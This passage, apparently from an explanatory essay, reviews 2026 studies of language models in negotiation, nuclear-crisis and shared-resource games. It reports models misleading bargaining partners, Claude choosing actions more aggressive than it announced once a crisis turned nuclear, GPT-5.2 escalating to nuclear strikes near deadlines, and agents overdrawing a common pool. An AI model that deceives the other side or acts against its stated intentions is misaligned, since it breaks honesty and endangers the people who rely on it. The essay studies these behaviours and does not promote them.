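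A reader's comment on the post suggests replacing the threat of an all-out fight with graduated penalties. Suppose each side insists on 51 per cent of the resource and destroys whatever the other takes beyond 49 per cent, plus half a percentage point for every point its own share falls short of 51. Both sides end up with 47 per cent, so the clash destroys only 6 per cent of the resource.

The post's author conjectures that private information won't change which remedies are most promising. In DiGiovanni and Clifton's war example, flexible demands alone wouldn't help a strong defender that couldn't safely prove its strength.

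### How language models bargain with secrets

Researchers have mostly tested language models in games where the models can talk and make offers but can't inspect each other's code. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, bargain with copies of themselves over the price of groceries. The buyer and seller each had a private price limit, and the two had six rounds to reach a deal. In some games, one side knew both limits and the other knew only its own.

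Buyers who didn't know the seller's limit got 58 to 70 per cent of the gains from trade, and sellers who didn't know the buyer's limit got 62 to 68 per cent, although theory suggests that the informed side should get most of the gains. In about two-thirds of games, the uninformed side's opening offer went beyond what the other side could accept. The informed side knew that a deal was possible and conceded more.

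Ignorance worked like committing to a tough position. But an excessive demand in this game only used up one of six rounds, whereas a side that takes too much in a gradual resource grab may start a war.

The informed side also tried to mislead the other. Another language model rated its honesty between 1.0 and 1.3 on a scale from 0 to 4, where 1 means misleading but technically true. The deception didn't get it better prices. Miceli-Barone and colleagues mention a similar finding by Cosentino and colleagues (2026), whose models built accurate pictures of their opponents but failed to use them to win concessions.

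Some models use their offers to learn what the other side will pay. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) reports 15,000 negotiations among five models, in which each side had a private limit. The most successful model opened far above its cost as a seller and lowered its price gradually. It got the largest share of the gains and the most deals. Models that conceded quickly did worst as buyers. The instructions recommended bold opening offers and gradual concessions, so the results show that some models can carry out this kind of screening, not that they would discover it themselves. The seller also started high and came down, which is the opposite direction from salami tactics.

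*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) compared how nine models bargained in 9,840 negotiations with a perfect Bayesian equilibrium. Only the buyer knew whether demand for its product was high or low. The models reached a deal 98.9 per cent of the time but took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in equilibrium. With the discount factors in the main experiment, they lost about a third of the possible gains, mostly through delay, while equilibrium play would have lost less than 4 per cent.

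In equilibrium, high-demand buyers settle in the first round and low-demand buyers take about 1.5 rounds on average. The models took 2.88 and 3.08 rounds respectively, so their settlement time revealed much less about the buyer's type.

Liang and Xu also told each model how patient both were supposed to be. The experiment's design could explain some of the variation in how the gains were divided, and these instructions accounted for 90 per cent of that explainable variation. A company could therefore benefit from telling its agent to bargain more patiently than the company itself would. Outside the experiment, though, a rival would have reason to doubt a company's claim that its agent is patient, because any company could make that claim.

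### Crises and shared resources

In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) tested GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini in 320 repeated games. In each round, every player chose either to attack or to do nothing, and any attack ended the game. A player did best by attacking a peaceful opponent and worst by staying peaceful under attack. The games lasted at most ten rounds, but players knew this in only one version.

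| Version | Games ending in an attack | Average peaceful rounds before an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Two players, unknown length | 65% | 0.02 |
| Two players with public messages | 42.5% | 0.03 |
| Three players, unknown length | 81.3% | 0.5 |
| Two players, known length | 100% | 1.7 |

Messages reduced attacks even though they weren't binding. When attacks happened, they usually came at once. This isn't evidence against gradual encroachment, because the players could only attack all-out.

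In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 crisis games that allowed gradual escalation. Each turn, a model publicly announced an intention and privately chose one of 30 actions, from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

Claude escalated steadily. At low stakes its actions matched its announcements 84 per cent of the time, but once a crisis reached the nuclear level, most of its actions were more aggressive than it had announced. This resembles the behaviour of the bad partner with a lot to gain from cheating in Kreps's *Screening for Mr. Good Bob*, who behaves well until the stakes reach their maximum.

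GPT-5.2 changed more abruptly. In games without a deadline, it usually stopped at nuclear posturing and lost every time. In games with a deadline, it typically escalated close to a full nuclear attack and won 75 per cent of the time. Its opponents expected its earlier restraint to continue. In one game, Gemini predicted a conventional offensive on the final turn, but GPT-5.2 chose a large nuclear strike, which a random accident in the simulation turned into all-out war. An encroacher that has inferred a defender's limit from past concessions could make the same mistake as a deadline approaches. Payne can't fully separate the effect of deadlines from other differences between the scenarios.

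No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, so none used appeasement to keep the peace. Payne suggests that the models may have treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation, or that their training may have made escalation easier to learn than giving in.

AI systems can also exhaust a resource without attacking anyone. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) describes a game in which four language-model agents draw on a shared pool of $120 for up to 12 rounds. Whatever they leave doubles after each round, up to the original $120. The pool recovers fully if each agent takes $15 a round, but if each takes $18, it shrinks to $96 after one round and $48 after two, which isn't enough for a third round at that rate.

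*Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) reports that groups of language-model agents overused a shared resource in this self-defeating way, and attributes the overuse to a failure of coordination. In its game, the resource followed fixed rules and the agents were in identical positions, so better information about the resource probably would not have been enough to save it.

### What greater capability changes

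More capable models made fewer costly mistakes in Liang and Xu's experiment. The weakest group accepted loss-making contracts in 19.2 per cent of negotiations, the middle group in 0.6 per cent, and the strongest group never did. The strongest models also secured 98.9 per cent of the possible gains before discounting, compared with 91 per cent for the weakest. But they took longer to reach agreement, although theory predicts nearly immediate deals.

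More capable models did not reliably get the larger share. Alibaba's strongest model, Qwen3-Max, kept only 27 per cent of the gains when it sold to the strongest models from OpenAI and Google. Developers have since released more capable models than those tested, so some of the mistakes may already have disappeared.

Training a model to maximise its own profit can make agreement harder. Miceli-Barone and colleagues did this with a small model, Qwen3-8B. Training it as a seller raised prices and made it less honest, and in one version the average price was above the buyer's limit. When they trained the buyer and seller together, the two closed fewer deals than before, and their combined gains fell by up to 14 per cent of the amount available.
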